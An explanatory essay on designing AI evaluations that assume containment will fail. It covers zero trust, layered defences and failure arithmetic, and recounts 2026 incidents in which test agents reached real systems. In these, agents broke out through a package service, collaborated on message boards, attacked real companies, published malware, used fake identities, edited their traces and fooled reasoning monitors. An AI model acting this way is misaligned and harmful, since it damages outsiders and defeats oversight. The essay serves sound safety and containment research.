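# Designing AI evaluations on the assumption that containment will fail

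## What does it mean to assume that containment will fail?

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line, that works through a task over many steps without a person directing each one. An evaluation tests what such a model can do or tends to do. Developers conduct evaluations before they release a model, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute conduct others, and specialist firms build many of the test environments. Because an agent writes and executes code, testers give each run, or single attempt at a task, a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment with its own files and network. The agent should not be able to reach anything outside the sandbox.

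Hacking tests strain that arrangement the most. In a common format, the capture-the-flag challenge, the model reads a fictional scenario, learns that a secret string (the flag) is on another machine on the network, and has to break in and retrieve it by any method that works. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, started its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with 40 such challenges. By July 2026, the company had more than 141,000 runs to search for signs of unintended internet access.

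Models in these tests usually run without cyber safeguards, the filters that read a released model's inputs and outputs and block requests for things like malware. Testers switch the filters off because they learn very little about the model from a blocked request, and a developer deciding how strong the filters need to be has to know what a user who got past them could do. Anthropic says the aim is "to measure what the underlying model can do" and adds that this is safe only if the test is properly contained. The models in its hacking tests kept their safety training, but the sandbox still has to prevent much of the harm that the filters would prevent in public use.

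Hacking tests make containment harder to maintain. Anthropic points out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that these tests favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. In 2026, agents from several developers reached real systems during such tests, some by exploiting a flaw in the sandbox and others through a connection that someone had left open. A containment failure is any case in which a run affects systems outside those intended. A breakout is a containment failure in which the agent defeats the sandbox or a network barrier to reach those systems.

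### Building as if the attacker were already inside

Security engineers faced a version of this problem long before there were agents to test, and they answered it with "assume breach", the principle of designing each part of a system as if the barriers in front of it had already failed. Microsoft dates its own assume-breach strategy to 2009. In December 2010 Debora Plunkett, who headed the defensive side of the US National Security Agency (NSA), said publicly, "We have to build our systems on the assumption that adversaries will get in," according to Fox News. She added that the agency had to treat every component as unsafe. The trade journalist Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, saw little new in this, since good security was already layered and already allowed for breaches.

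The older approach to network security was to defend a perimeter, but an intruder who gets through the firewall can then move from machine to machine unhindered. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, compares this to an airport, where passengers pass one security checkpoint into a boarding area and everyone there has the same level of trust. The checkpoint can apply no further rule to anyone who is past it. Zero trust, the approach the guide defines, shrinks the area of shared trust by moving the checks close to each thing worth protecting. It checks every request separately and grants only the minimum access the request needs.

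"Assume breach" is one of the guiding principles of zero trust. NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) describes it as operating on the assumption that an adversary is already in the environment, which in practice means denying access by default and logging and inspecting activity. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) repeats the principle alongside "never trust, always verify." Prevention is still necessary. Microsoft calls preventing breaches critical but wants preventive measures tested continuously, so it has its own staff simulate break-ins to see how well its defenders detect and respond to them.

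The principle changes in two ways when it is applied to an AI test instead of an office network. First, the office attacker comes in from outside, whereas an evaluator deliberately puts a capable attacker inside and asks it to attack something. Zero trust suits this well because it already assumes hostile activity inside the network. The second change is harder to handle, because much of what needs protecting belongs to other people or organisations. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders, so a tester can put a check in front of its own passwords and neighbouring machines but not in front of somebody else's database. The edge of the tester's own network is the last checkpoint it controls. An agent that gets past it meets only whatever defences the outsider has, and these may be poor. Neither of the two affected organisations that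 Anthropic managed to reach in July had detected the intrusion.

### Preventing, detecting and limiting

NSA says that zero trust, done properly, should "prevent, detect, and contain intrusions" faster than older designs. Those are three jobs, and a test environment can do one of them well and the others hardly at all. (NSA's "contain" means limiting the damage of an intrusion that has already happened. "Containment" in AI testing usually covers the whole effort to keep a run inside.)

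Prevention lowers the chance that a run gets out. It includes hardened sandboxes and egress controls, which are rules or devices that limit the outside systems a machine may contact. Detection shortens the time until somebody knows. It includes decoys that raise an alert when touched, and monitors, which are programs, often AI models, that read an agent's actions, reasoning or network traffic for signs of trouble. Limiting reduces what a run can do once it is out. Keeping credentials away from the agent is the plainest example. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that nobody can steal a credential through a sandbox it never entered, whatever the agent was trying to do. The same engineering post divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could cause, or "blast radius". Better safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood, while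 the possible damage grows as models gain abilities and access.

NSA gives an example of how a network can limit and detect an attack it failed to prevent. An attacker takes over one employee's device. On a conventional network, the attacker then uses that employee's credentials to map the network, gain higher privileges and spread to large stores of data. On a zero-trust network, the takeover still succeeds, but segmentation and separate checks on each request keep the attacker to a small area, and monitoring detects the odd behaviour sooner. NSA offers this as an illustration and gives no measurements, so it is a fairly good argument for the design rather than a test result.

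A related idea is defence in depth, which means arranging several protective layers so that the failure of one does not defeat the rest. Using many security products does not by itself achieve this. The NSA criticises perimeter defences with "multiple layers of disjointed security technologies" that still failed to keep attackers out. Organisations that know the principle also don't always apply it. Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that its affected tests had depended mostly on one safeguard, a correctly configured environment. The configuration was wrong, and nothing behind it detected the problem while the runs were in progress.

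### Older proposals for boxing an AI

Writers on AI risk had reached similar conclusions well before AI agents were capable enough to need containing. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed ways of limiting what a very capable AI could do. One was boxing, which *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) describes as "physical or informational containment, limiting sensors and actuators". Another was the tripwire, a mechanism "to automatically detect and react to various kinds of containment failure". In today's test environments, a tripwire is any condition that automatically raises an alert or stops a run. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to that part of the book, mentions that tripwires might work together with "honey pots" that tempt an untrustworthy system into revealing itself. It adds that such methods seem only to stall a superintelligence,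 without making it safe to use.

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy discussed containment as a software problem. They agreed that it was not a long-term solution and treated it as a tool for testing systems not yet shown to be safe. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), they had warned that for an AI of human-level intelligence "testing itself may not be safe", because the system might tamper with its test environment or copy itself to the internet.

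Much of the 2017 paper reads like a specification for assume breach. Babcock and colleagues found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities in the previous two years, often enough to suggest that many more would follow. They therefore proposed combining mechanisms from different families (physical disconnection, restricted programming languages, operating-system sandboxes, virtual machines, instruction-by-instruction emulation) so that a bug in one would not compromise the others. They considered network disconnection insufficient because it does not protect the monitoring system or the integrity of the test from the AI being tested. They also wanted intrusion detection around these layers, so that a failed escape attempt would alert the developers, who could then shut the AI down before it built on its progress.

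They also sorted containment measures by how much each would burden developers. "Light" containment meant firewalls, virtual machines and software sandboxes, which were convenient enough that researchers would use them. "Medium" containment included live supervision by an independent system, which developers would test with drills. "Heavy" containment meant measures such as restricting the system to a few yes-or-no answers, which they expected would be impractical for developers trying to keep up with competitors. On that scale, the evaluations that went wrong in 2026 had light containment, and the live monitoring that Anthropic added afterwards is a step towards medium.

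The early writers on containment look partly wrong so far about the source of the danger. They expected it to come from an AI with drives of its own, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. In its September 2026 assessment of its incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task. The agents were recklessly trying to capture a flag. A container has to hold in that case too, which is more ordinary because the tester supplies the motive. The early writers better anticipated how people would behave. They feared that developers would ignore or disable tripwires that seemed to give false alarms. Anthropic reports something close to this in its training environments, though not in its evaluations. Automated monitors flagged faulty environments, and human reviewers in some cases dismissed the flags as false positives.

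### The arithmetic of many runs

A single evaluation run is very unlikely to go wrong, but with enough runs, some probably will. In its first review, Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems, or about 1 in 23,500.

Suppose that every run has the same probability *p* of a containment failure, and that runs do not influence one another. One run stays inside with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* runs all stay inside with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 23,500:

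| Number of runs | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 35% |
| 100,000 | 4.3 | 99% |

The chance of at least one containment failure passes one half at around 16,300 runs, so a laboratory that tests beyond this scale and plans for no failures is planning for the less likely outcome.

These figures are illustrative and should not be used as a forecast, because the real failures had a common cause. All of them happened in environments from one outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left internet access open, and four of the six affected runs were attempts at the same challenge. The count is also uncertain, because Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts and a later one found a fourth incident and a seventh run. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases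 as serious. Seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, but those transcripts include non-hacking evaluations and training logs, so that rate is a poor guide to the risk in the next hacking test.

A made-up example shows how a shared cause changes the calculation. Suppose the average failure rate is still 1 in 23,500 runs, but all the risk is in the 1% of environments that have an open connection. Each run in one of those environments then has a 1 in 235 chance of failing. A tester who does 10,000 runs in a single environment now has only a 1% chance of seeing any failures, compared with 35% if the risk were spread evenly. But if that environment has an open connection, the tester should expect about 43 failures.

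If the bunched failures share a cause, the first alert is evidence about every other run in the same environment, so the sensible response is to stop all of them. Stopping only the run that got out would be enough if failures were independent. One careful inspection of the environment beforehand could also prevent all the failures with that cause, with less effort than checking runs individually.

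### The arithmetic of layers

Layering several defenses seems to make escape much less likely. Suppose a sandbox, an egress control and a monitor each miss 1 escape attempt in 10. If their misses are independent, an attempt gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that 5% of attempts encounter a weakness that defeats all three layers at once, such as a shared password or a wrong assumption used to configure every layer. Those attempts always succeed, and the other 95% succeed 1 time in 1,000. The total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, some fifty times the figure for independent layers. Adding a fourth layer as good as the others only reduces the total to 5.0% if the same weakness defeats it too. Halving the proportion of attempts that encounter the weakness reduces the total to 2.6%. In this example, making the layers more different therefore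 helps more than adding another one, which is consistent with Babcock and colleagues' call for dissimilar mechanisms.

Two layers of containment can share a weakness that is hard to notice. During one of the 2026 incidents, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later tried that transcript on a new set of monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. The monitors would have missed the incident because the same reasoning misled them too. The model's own restraint and the monitors were nominally separate layers, but one false premise defeated both. A monitor that checked only the destinations of network traffic would not have had this weakness, though it would have had others.

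The miss rate of 1 in 10 is invented but within a realistic range for a single AI-based check. Anthropic reports that its coding product's classifier, which approves or blocks commands, misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user asked for. Three independent checks with that miss rate would together miss about 1 in 200 such actions.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that one will get through the layers. On a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, Anthropic puts the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 at roughly 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. Escaping a sandbox is a different problem, but the risk compounds in the same way. If a set of layers misses 1 in 1,000 attempts, an agent that makes 100 independent attempts has an almost 10% chance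 of getting through. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, which is enough time for a great many attempts. The strongest reason for attaching an alarm to a barrier that is holding is that ending a run at its first failed attempt prevents the other 99.

### Time outside

When an agent does get out, what matters is how long it stays there. Time outside is the period from the moment a run first affects an unintended system to the moment it can no longer do so:

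time outside = time to detect + time to decide + time to stop

Time to detect ends when an alert reaches a person or program that can act on it. Time to decide includes working out whether the alert is real and what to shut down. Time to stop lasts until the run has ended and any credentials or network access it had no longer work.

If an alert arrives 6 minutes after first contact, an engineer needs 50 minutes to read the logs and decide what to do, and the shutdown takes 4 minutes, time outside is an hour. A detector twice as fast would save 3 minutes. Letting the monitor end the run without human approval would save 50, but it would also end some harmless runs and might spoil the measurement. The classifier that Anthropic introduced in August 2026 works this way: it blocks a flagged action before it executes, ends the task and then alerts a human. This keeps time outside close to zero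 for the attempts it recognises, but does nothing about those it misses.

Without working detection, the first term is much larger than the others. The earliest of the three incidents in Anthropic's first report dated from April 2026, and the company found them in late July. The runs had ended on their own long before then, so their length limited the time outside containment, rather than any decision by the testers.

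The expected harm from a run is roughly the chance that containment fails, times the harm done per hour outside containment, times the number of hours outside. Prevention reduces the first factor, limiting reduces the second, and detection and shutdown reduce the third. The formula is crude because harm does not occur at a constant rate. In one of the incidents, an agent published a malicious software package that stayed public for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in that time. Withdrawing the package sooner might have spared some of them, but it could not have undone the first installation.

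## How have agents reached real systems during tests?

In 2026, agents left their tests in three ways, each of which needs a different fix. Some defeated the sandbox or a network barrier. Others found an open connection in an environment that the tester believed was sealed. The rest misused internet access that the tester had given them for a purpose such as downloading tools, using it on people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test.

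### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find a software flaw and write a working attack on it. Some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, with reduced safeguards. Agents using an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents, caused most of the trouble. The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents could reach an internal package service, a server that let them install software without contacting outside sites. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI identifies that server as the agents' main way out.

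The misuse of the package service began two months earlier, during training, in a task unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive that it could not reach. It searched at length for another way and tried unsuccessfully to reach outside through the package service. Four days later, an agent that lacked a different file left a note on the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. They could do this without attacking anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login. By 26 May some had found a flaw in the service that gave them internet access. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator control of the service, and their heavy use made it fail on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it had found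 and resumed hacking tests on 7 July.

Agents were on the internet again the next day. On 9 July two of them independently took control of the virtual machine that contained their sandboxes. One then tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it, so it got out by exploiting the package service. The agents had inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their tasks. They found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public web and used them, along with flaws in the company's own systems, to break in. Between 11 and 13 July they executed code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

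The agents also affected outsiders other than Hugging Face. They took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing service, had left open without a password, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal says that its own platform was not compromised. At another company, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1", the agents used a customer's leaked credentials to store files. They also attacked OpenAI's own research systems. Some planted a doctored copy of a test program in the package service to try to get their target machine to load it, but OpenAI found no sign that any machine did. On 19 July, agents spread through part of the research cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

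Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used the message board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

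In a possible smaller precedent from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reportedly posted details of a sandbox exploit on public websites during an Anthropic evaluation, according to the AI Incident Database.

### Connections left open at one testing firm

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have disclosed cases of agents reaching real systems during tests built or run by the same firm, Irregular. Anthropic has given by far the fullest account. In its four incidents, the prompt told Claude it had no internet access and did not specify which systems were in scope. The connection was in fact open, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

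The most damaging incident involved Claude Opus 4.7 and an invented company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude realised in all four runs that the company was real, but this never made it stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

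In the incident with the malicious software package, Claude Mythos 5 found a setup guide inside its fictional environment that told employees to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Claude decided to publish a malicious package under that name so that the fictional company would install it. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. To buy a number, it tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, including one that belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages for malware. Claude used credentials from that system to enter the company's database. According to Anthropic, Claude did not know that the company existed when it published the package.

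An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets after it failed to reach the simulated one, and it broke into one company's web application using well-known techniques. It stopped when it identified the compromised machine as part of a cloud account unrelated to the challenge. In the remaining incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely, and its preliminary view is that the incident was no more severe than the others.

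The OpenAI case looks much like the Opus 4.7 case. In a post about tests by outside partners, OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular told the models they had no internet access when they did. A fictional target's name matched a real domain. A model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular has found no impact beyond that site's own data.

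Meta has disclosed much less. It confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). The radio reporter Huo (2026) called the company's statement "very brief and vague". Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective.

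Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a test run by Irregular in May. It guessed passwords until it got into one protected system, and it reached the others with credentials it found in a public repository. Google says Gemini ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. Google knew about the intrusions in July but did not disclose them until a newspaper asked in September, because it believed they had done no harm. The headline of the press report that Willison quotes described the incident as the first known "breakout" by Google's AI, which is misleading if Gemini left through a connection that was already open.

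According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the clash of names arose in a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee get at a company's production database. Irregular checks its invented company names against existing companies and websites, but this time it missed a little-known domain. It says that all the later disclosures by its customers "refer to the same underlying issue" as Anthropic's first report and are not materially separate incidents. That is reasonable if the issue is open internet access, but Irregular also says the issue is a single test scenario. This is harder to accept because Anthropic's first three incidents each used a different scenario and Google's model entered three companies' systems.

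### Internet access granted on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a real attacker. The agents' task was to break through a cyber range, a simulated network built for hacking exercises. AISI ran the task 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs.

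Most of these actions came from one line of activity by an agent using Claude Mythos 5. It tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities it had created to press the maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people, some of them carrying harmful code, and tried to plant hidden instructions that other AI coding tools might follow. One person who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on human vigilance.

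Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%) and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%). The other five models had no recorded cases in 44 runs combined. These rates are not directly comparable because the runs affected one another. A Mythos 5 agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and files that later agents found and used. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public. AISI could not reset the internet between runs, and some of the 10 runs might have stayed within bounds if it could.

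The AISI prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not. It did not explain what they could do with the open internet, so an agent could treat the rest of the internet as a tool for reaching the target, and one agent did so.

OpenAI's agents did something similar on a larger scale during training. In September, outside researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by the agents on DSEwiki, a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents were doing web research tasks, and their web access was supposed to be controlled. But TechSpot explains that the wiki accepted edits through the kind of request that normally only retrieves a page,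 so an agent with permission to read could also write. They used this to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. When a moderator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, one agent created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ".

More cases came out over the following weeks. A researcher at the nonprofit CivAI identified 18 more websites that the agents had used between May and July, although The Express Tribune (2026) described the behaviour as closer to spam than to hacking. The Wikimedia Foundation found edits to its wikis, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and hundreds of thousands of data queries. Willison also lists a report that OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a software package registry, in May.

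Another OpenAI case went beyond spam. On 18 June, a research model entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI notified the responsible Australian agency nearly three months later and said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). OpenAI has since added monitoring that lets staff stop training when a model misuses the internet. This suggests that the model had some permitted internet access, but it is less clear how it got from there into the portal.

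In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had misused their permission to access the live web. They had submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Another model had sent a false homicide report to the Philadelphia police through a portal for unsolved cases. The visa applications were incomplete, and the department had not processed any of them when Anthropic's reviewers found the activity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the models turned to the real site after practice versions failed to load. Because the models reached real systems by filling in forms, the risk of affecting such systems is not limited to cybersecurity tests.

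### Which cases would a stronger sandbox have stopped?

| Who ran it | Model | Internet access intended? | How the agent crossed the boundary | What it reached | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unreleased research model; GPT-5.6 Sol | No | Breakout through the package service | Hugging Face; a Modal customer; an account at "Organization 1" | Theft of credentials, internal data and private code |
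| Irregular and Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | No | Open connection | A company with the fictional target's name | Copying of user data; deletion of records |
| Irregular and Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | No | Open connection | PyPI; 15 systems; a security company's database | Malicious code on 15 systems; theft of credentials |
| Irregular and Anthropic | Unreleased research model | No | Open connection | One company's web application | Unauthorised access |
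| Irregular and Anthropic | Early Claude Opus 4.6 | No | Open connection | Third-party systems | Unauthorised access |
| Irregular, for OpenAI | Unnamed OpenAI model | No | Open connection | A real website | Limited to the site's own data, according to Irregular |
| Irregular, for Meta | Muse Spark | No | Open connection | An unnamed company | Not disclosed |
| Irregular, for Google | Gemini | No | Open connection | Three companies | None, according to Google |
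| AISI | Claude Mythos 5; GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Misused permission | GitHub; project maintainers and other people | None found |
| OpenAI (training) | Unnamed OpenAI models | Yes, with controls | Misused permission | DSEwiki and other websites | Thousands of unwanted posts |
| OpenAI | Research model | Apparently | Probably misused permission | Medicare statistics portal | Access to non-public files |
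| Anthropic | Claude models | Yes | Misused permission | State Department and Philadelphia police websites | 20 incomplete applications; a false homicide report |

A stronger sandbox would have prevented little if "stronger" means a tougher barrier between the agent and the machine that hosts it. The agents in Irregular's environments left through a connection that was already open. AISI kept its agents in virtual machines, and none tried to break out. Even at OpenAI, agents had reached the internet through the package service on 8 July, a day before any agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. A tougher barrier would probably have helped most on 19 July, when agents used a publicly known flaw to get out of a container and then moved through the connected machines.

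Stronger containment, if that means an environment with no route to the outside, would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face and all seven open-connection cases in the table. OpenAI would have had to do without the package service or replace it with something the agents could not use as a relay. Irregular would only have had to provide the isolation its customers thought they already had. The seven cases all came from one firm's test environments, so they are much weaker evidence than seven separate failures would be.

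Neither kind of sandbox stops an agent from misusing the permissions it has been given. AISI could have cut its range off from the internet, but it wanted to measure what an attacker can do with internet access. Narrower permissions are a better remedy in these cases. For example, a test could let an agent download tools but not open accounts or send messages.

Some cases could fit more than one group. The wiki case could count as a breakout if OpenAI had meant its controls to allow only reading, but misused permission seems the better description because the controls let the requests through and the wiki accepted them. The Hugging Face case involved both. The agents' first notes to each other were misused permission, since OpenAI had given them the login they used, but in July they reached the internet by attacking the service.

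### The dispute over cause

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and task. Anthropic argued that Claude had mistaken real companies for parts of the exercise because it had been told it had no internet access. The research model had also stopped once it realised that its target was real, which gave the company "cautious optimism".

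Anthropic withdrew much of that in September. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, and it faults the models for biased reasoning (reading the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm).

The main evidence comes from resampling, in which Anthropic restarted a model from a chosen point in the original transcript, edited what it could see, and checked whether it acted differently. If Claude Mythos 5 had acted because it mistakenly believed the internet was not real, stronger signs that it was real should have made the model stop. These signs made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of the model individual outputs from the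 incident without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, which shows that the outputs contained the necessary information and that the model was able to interpret it.

Of the other two models that Anthropic studied closely, Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly identified its target as a real company, so a false belief that it was in a simulation cannot explain its attack. It had assumed that it was authorised, and it went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that it was not. The research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring than it did in July, because it continued the attack in most of the resampled attempts. Google's Gemini has a better record, having stopped in all three of its intrusions, but conclusions from that case should also be cautious because nobody has published a similar experiment showing how often it would stop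 if it ran again.

Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is almost certainly right, and it does not conflict with the findings about the models. The damage required both an open connection and an agent willing to attack what lay beyond it, so removing either would have prevented it. Good isolation would have been enough in these incidents because the agents used basic techniques and an open path, but it may not be enough in future tests if an agent treats it as another obstacle. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they found new flaws in the package service and used them to get online. When Anthropic later gave its models tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking the sandbox boundary, Mythos 5 was the most willing of the models tested to leave the sandbox.

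Newer models do better, but not by enough to rely on. In a simulated copy of the package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 each did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how they would treat a real company.

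Irregular attributes the incident almost entirely to the set-up. The real website lacked common security practices and most leading models could exploit it easily, so Irregular does not think the incident reveals anything notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour. This is a fair point about capability, but it is less convincing about behaviour, because how easily a model can break into a website has no bearing on whether it should. Irregular also says that the vast majority of runs stayed inside the simulation. If the same scenario usually ended harmlessly, something in the agents' conduct must have varied from run to run.

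OpenAI blames both the models and the environment. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 26 August 2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. In its technical report, OpenAI traces part of the problem to training, in which agents were sometimes rewarded for results they reached by exploiting their environment. Probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI also lists circumstances of the test, including tasks that may have been impossible and messages from other agents that drew more of them in. In preliminary experiments, giving the agents the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its coding product cut their tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the original level. If that result holds up, the same model can behave very differently with different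 software and instructions, which makes a bad model harder to distinguish from a bad set-up than the dispute suggests.

Willison offered another explanation in August, that the Hugging Face agents lacked restraint because developers add safety behaviour late in training and OpenAI was still training the research model. That could partly explain the research model's behaviour. It does not explain the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale, or of Anthropic's models, which had been through their safety training.

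AISI also attributes the behaviour to several causes: the agent's persistence, AISI's own decision to allow open access, the lack of instructions about using that access, and an error in some prompts that led agents to believe the task had no legitimate solution. AISI notes that the error cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

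How a company classifies an incident affects when it discloses it. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and disclosed it the day after linking it to its own agents. It treated the wiki posts as misalignment and did not disclose them until outsiders had, as eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes. Yet in both cases, agents had used a shared service to exchange answers and ways around their restrictions.

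### How often does this happen?

Nobody knows how often agents reach real systems during tests, and the published rates are too different to average. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 1 run in 12. Anthropic's first review found real intrusions in about 1 run in 23,500, nearly two thousand times less often. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. AISI gave every agent internet access and included failed attempts in its count, while Anthropic counted successful intrusions across a large number of runs, most of which may have had no usable way out. To predict the next failure, a tester would need to know both how often a way out exists and how often agents try to leave when one does, but none of these figures separates the two.

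People found these cases by searching or by chance, so any count depends on how hard they looked. Anthropic found nothing else as serious as its four incidents in a second, much larger search, but in October it disclosed the visa applications and the false police report. Those cases presumably either counted as less severe or fell outside the search. Outside researchers uncovered OpenAI's activity on wikis, and others found more sites once they started looking. After the visa applications, a White House task force told AI companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately, according to Cross. If they comply, later counts should depend less on leaks and on what companies consider worth reporting.

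Independent review has so far covered only a small part of this. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, with about 1,300 transcripts, almost entirely from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt notes that their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the extent of the security compromise. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their findings, although METR (2026) says they could state whether they thought anything important was missing. Their work is good evidence of how the agents behaved that week, but it doesn't establish how far the agents got into Hugging Face or OpenAI.

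The transcripts also do not establish what the agents believed. AISI says it cannot be certain when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and its analysis so far has produced mixed results. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity and written reasoning and found only weak signs that the two might be inconsistent.

The harm is uncertain too. Most of the reassuring statements come from the companies that ran the tests or built the environments, and "no evidence of harm" is less reassuring when the victim was not monitoring its systems. Meta has not named the company whose systems its model entered or described what the model did there.

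## How reliable is the sandbox itself?

Testers usually build a sandbox from containers, virtual machines or both. Each gives an agent what looks like its own computer, but they differ in how much of the real machine the agent shares with everything else on it.

### Containers and virtual machines

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls other programs' access to memory, files and devices. A container is a group of programs that shares the kernel of its host machine with all the other containers there. The kernel keeps containers apart by limiting each one to its own files, processes and network. According to *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for agent sandboxes, sharing a kernel means that a kernel bug in one container "is a bug in all of them". An agent that exploits such a bug can take over the host and every other container on it.

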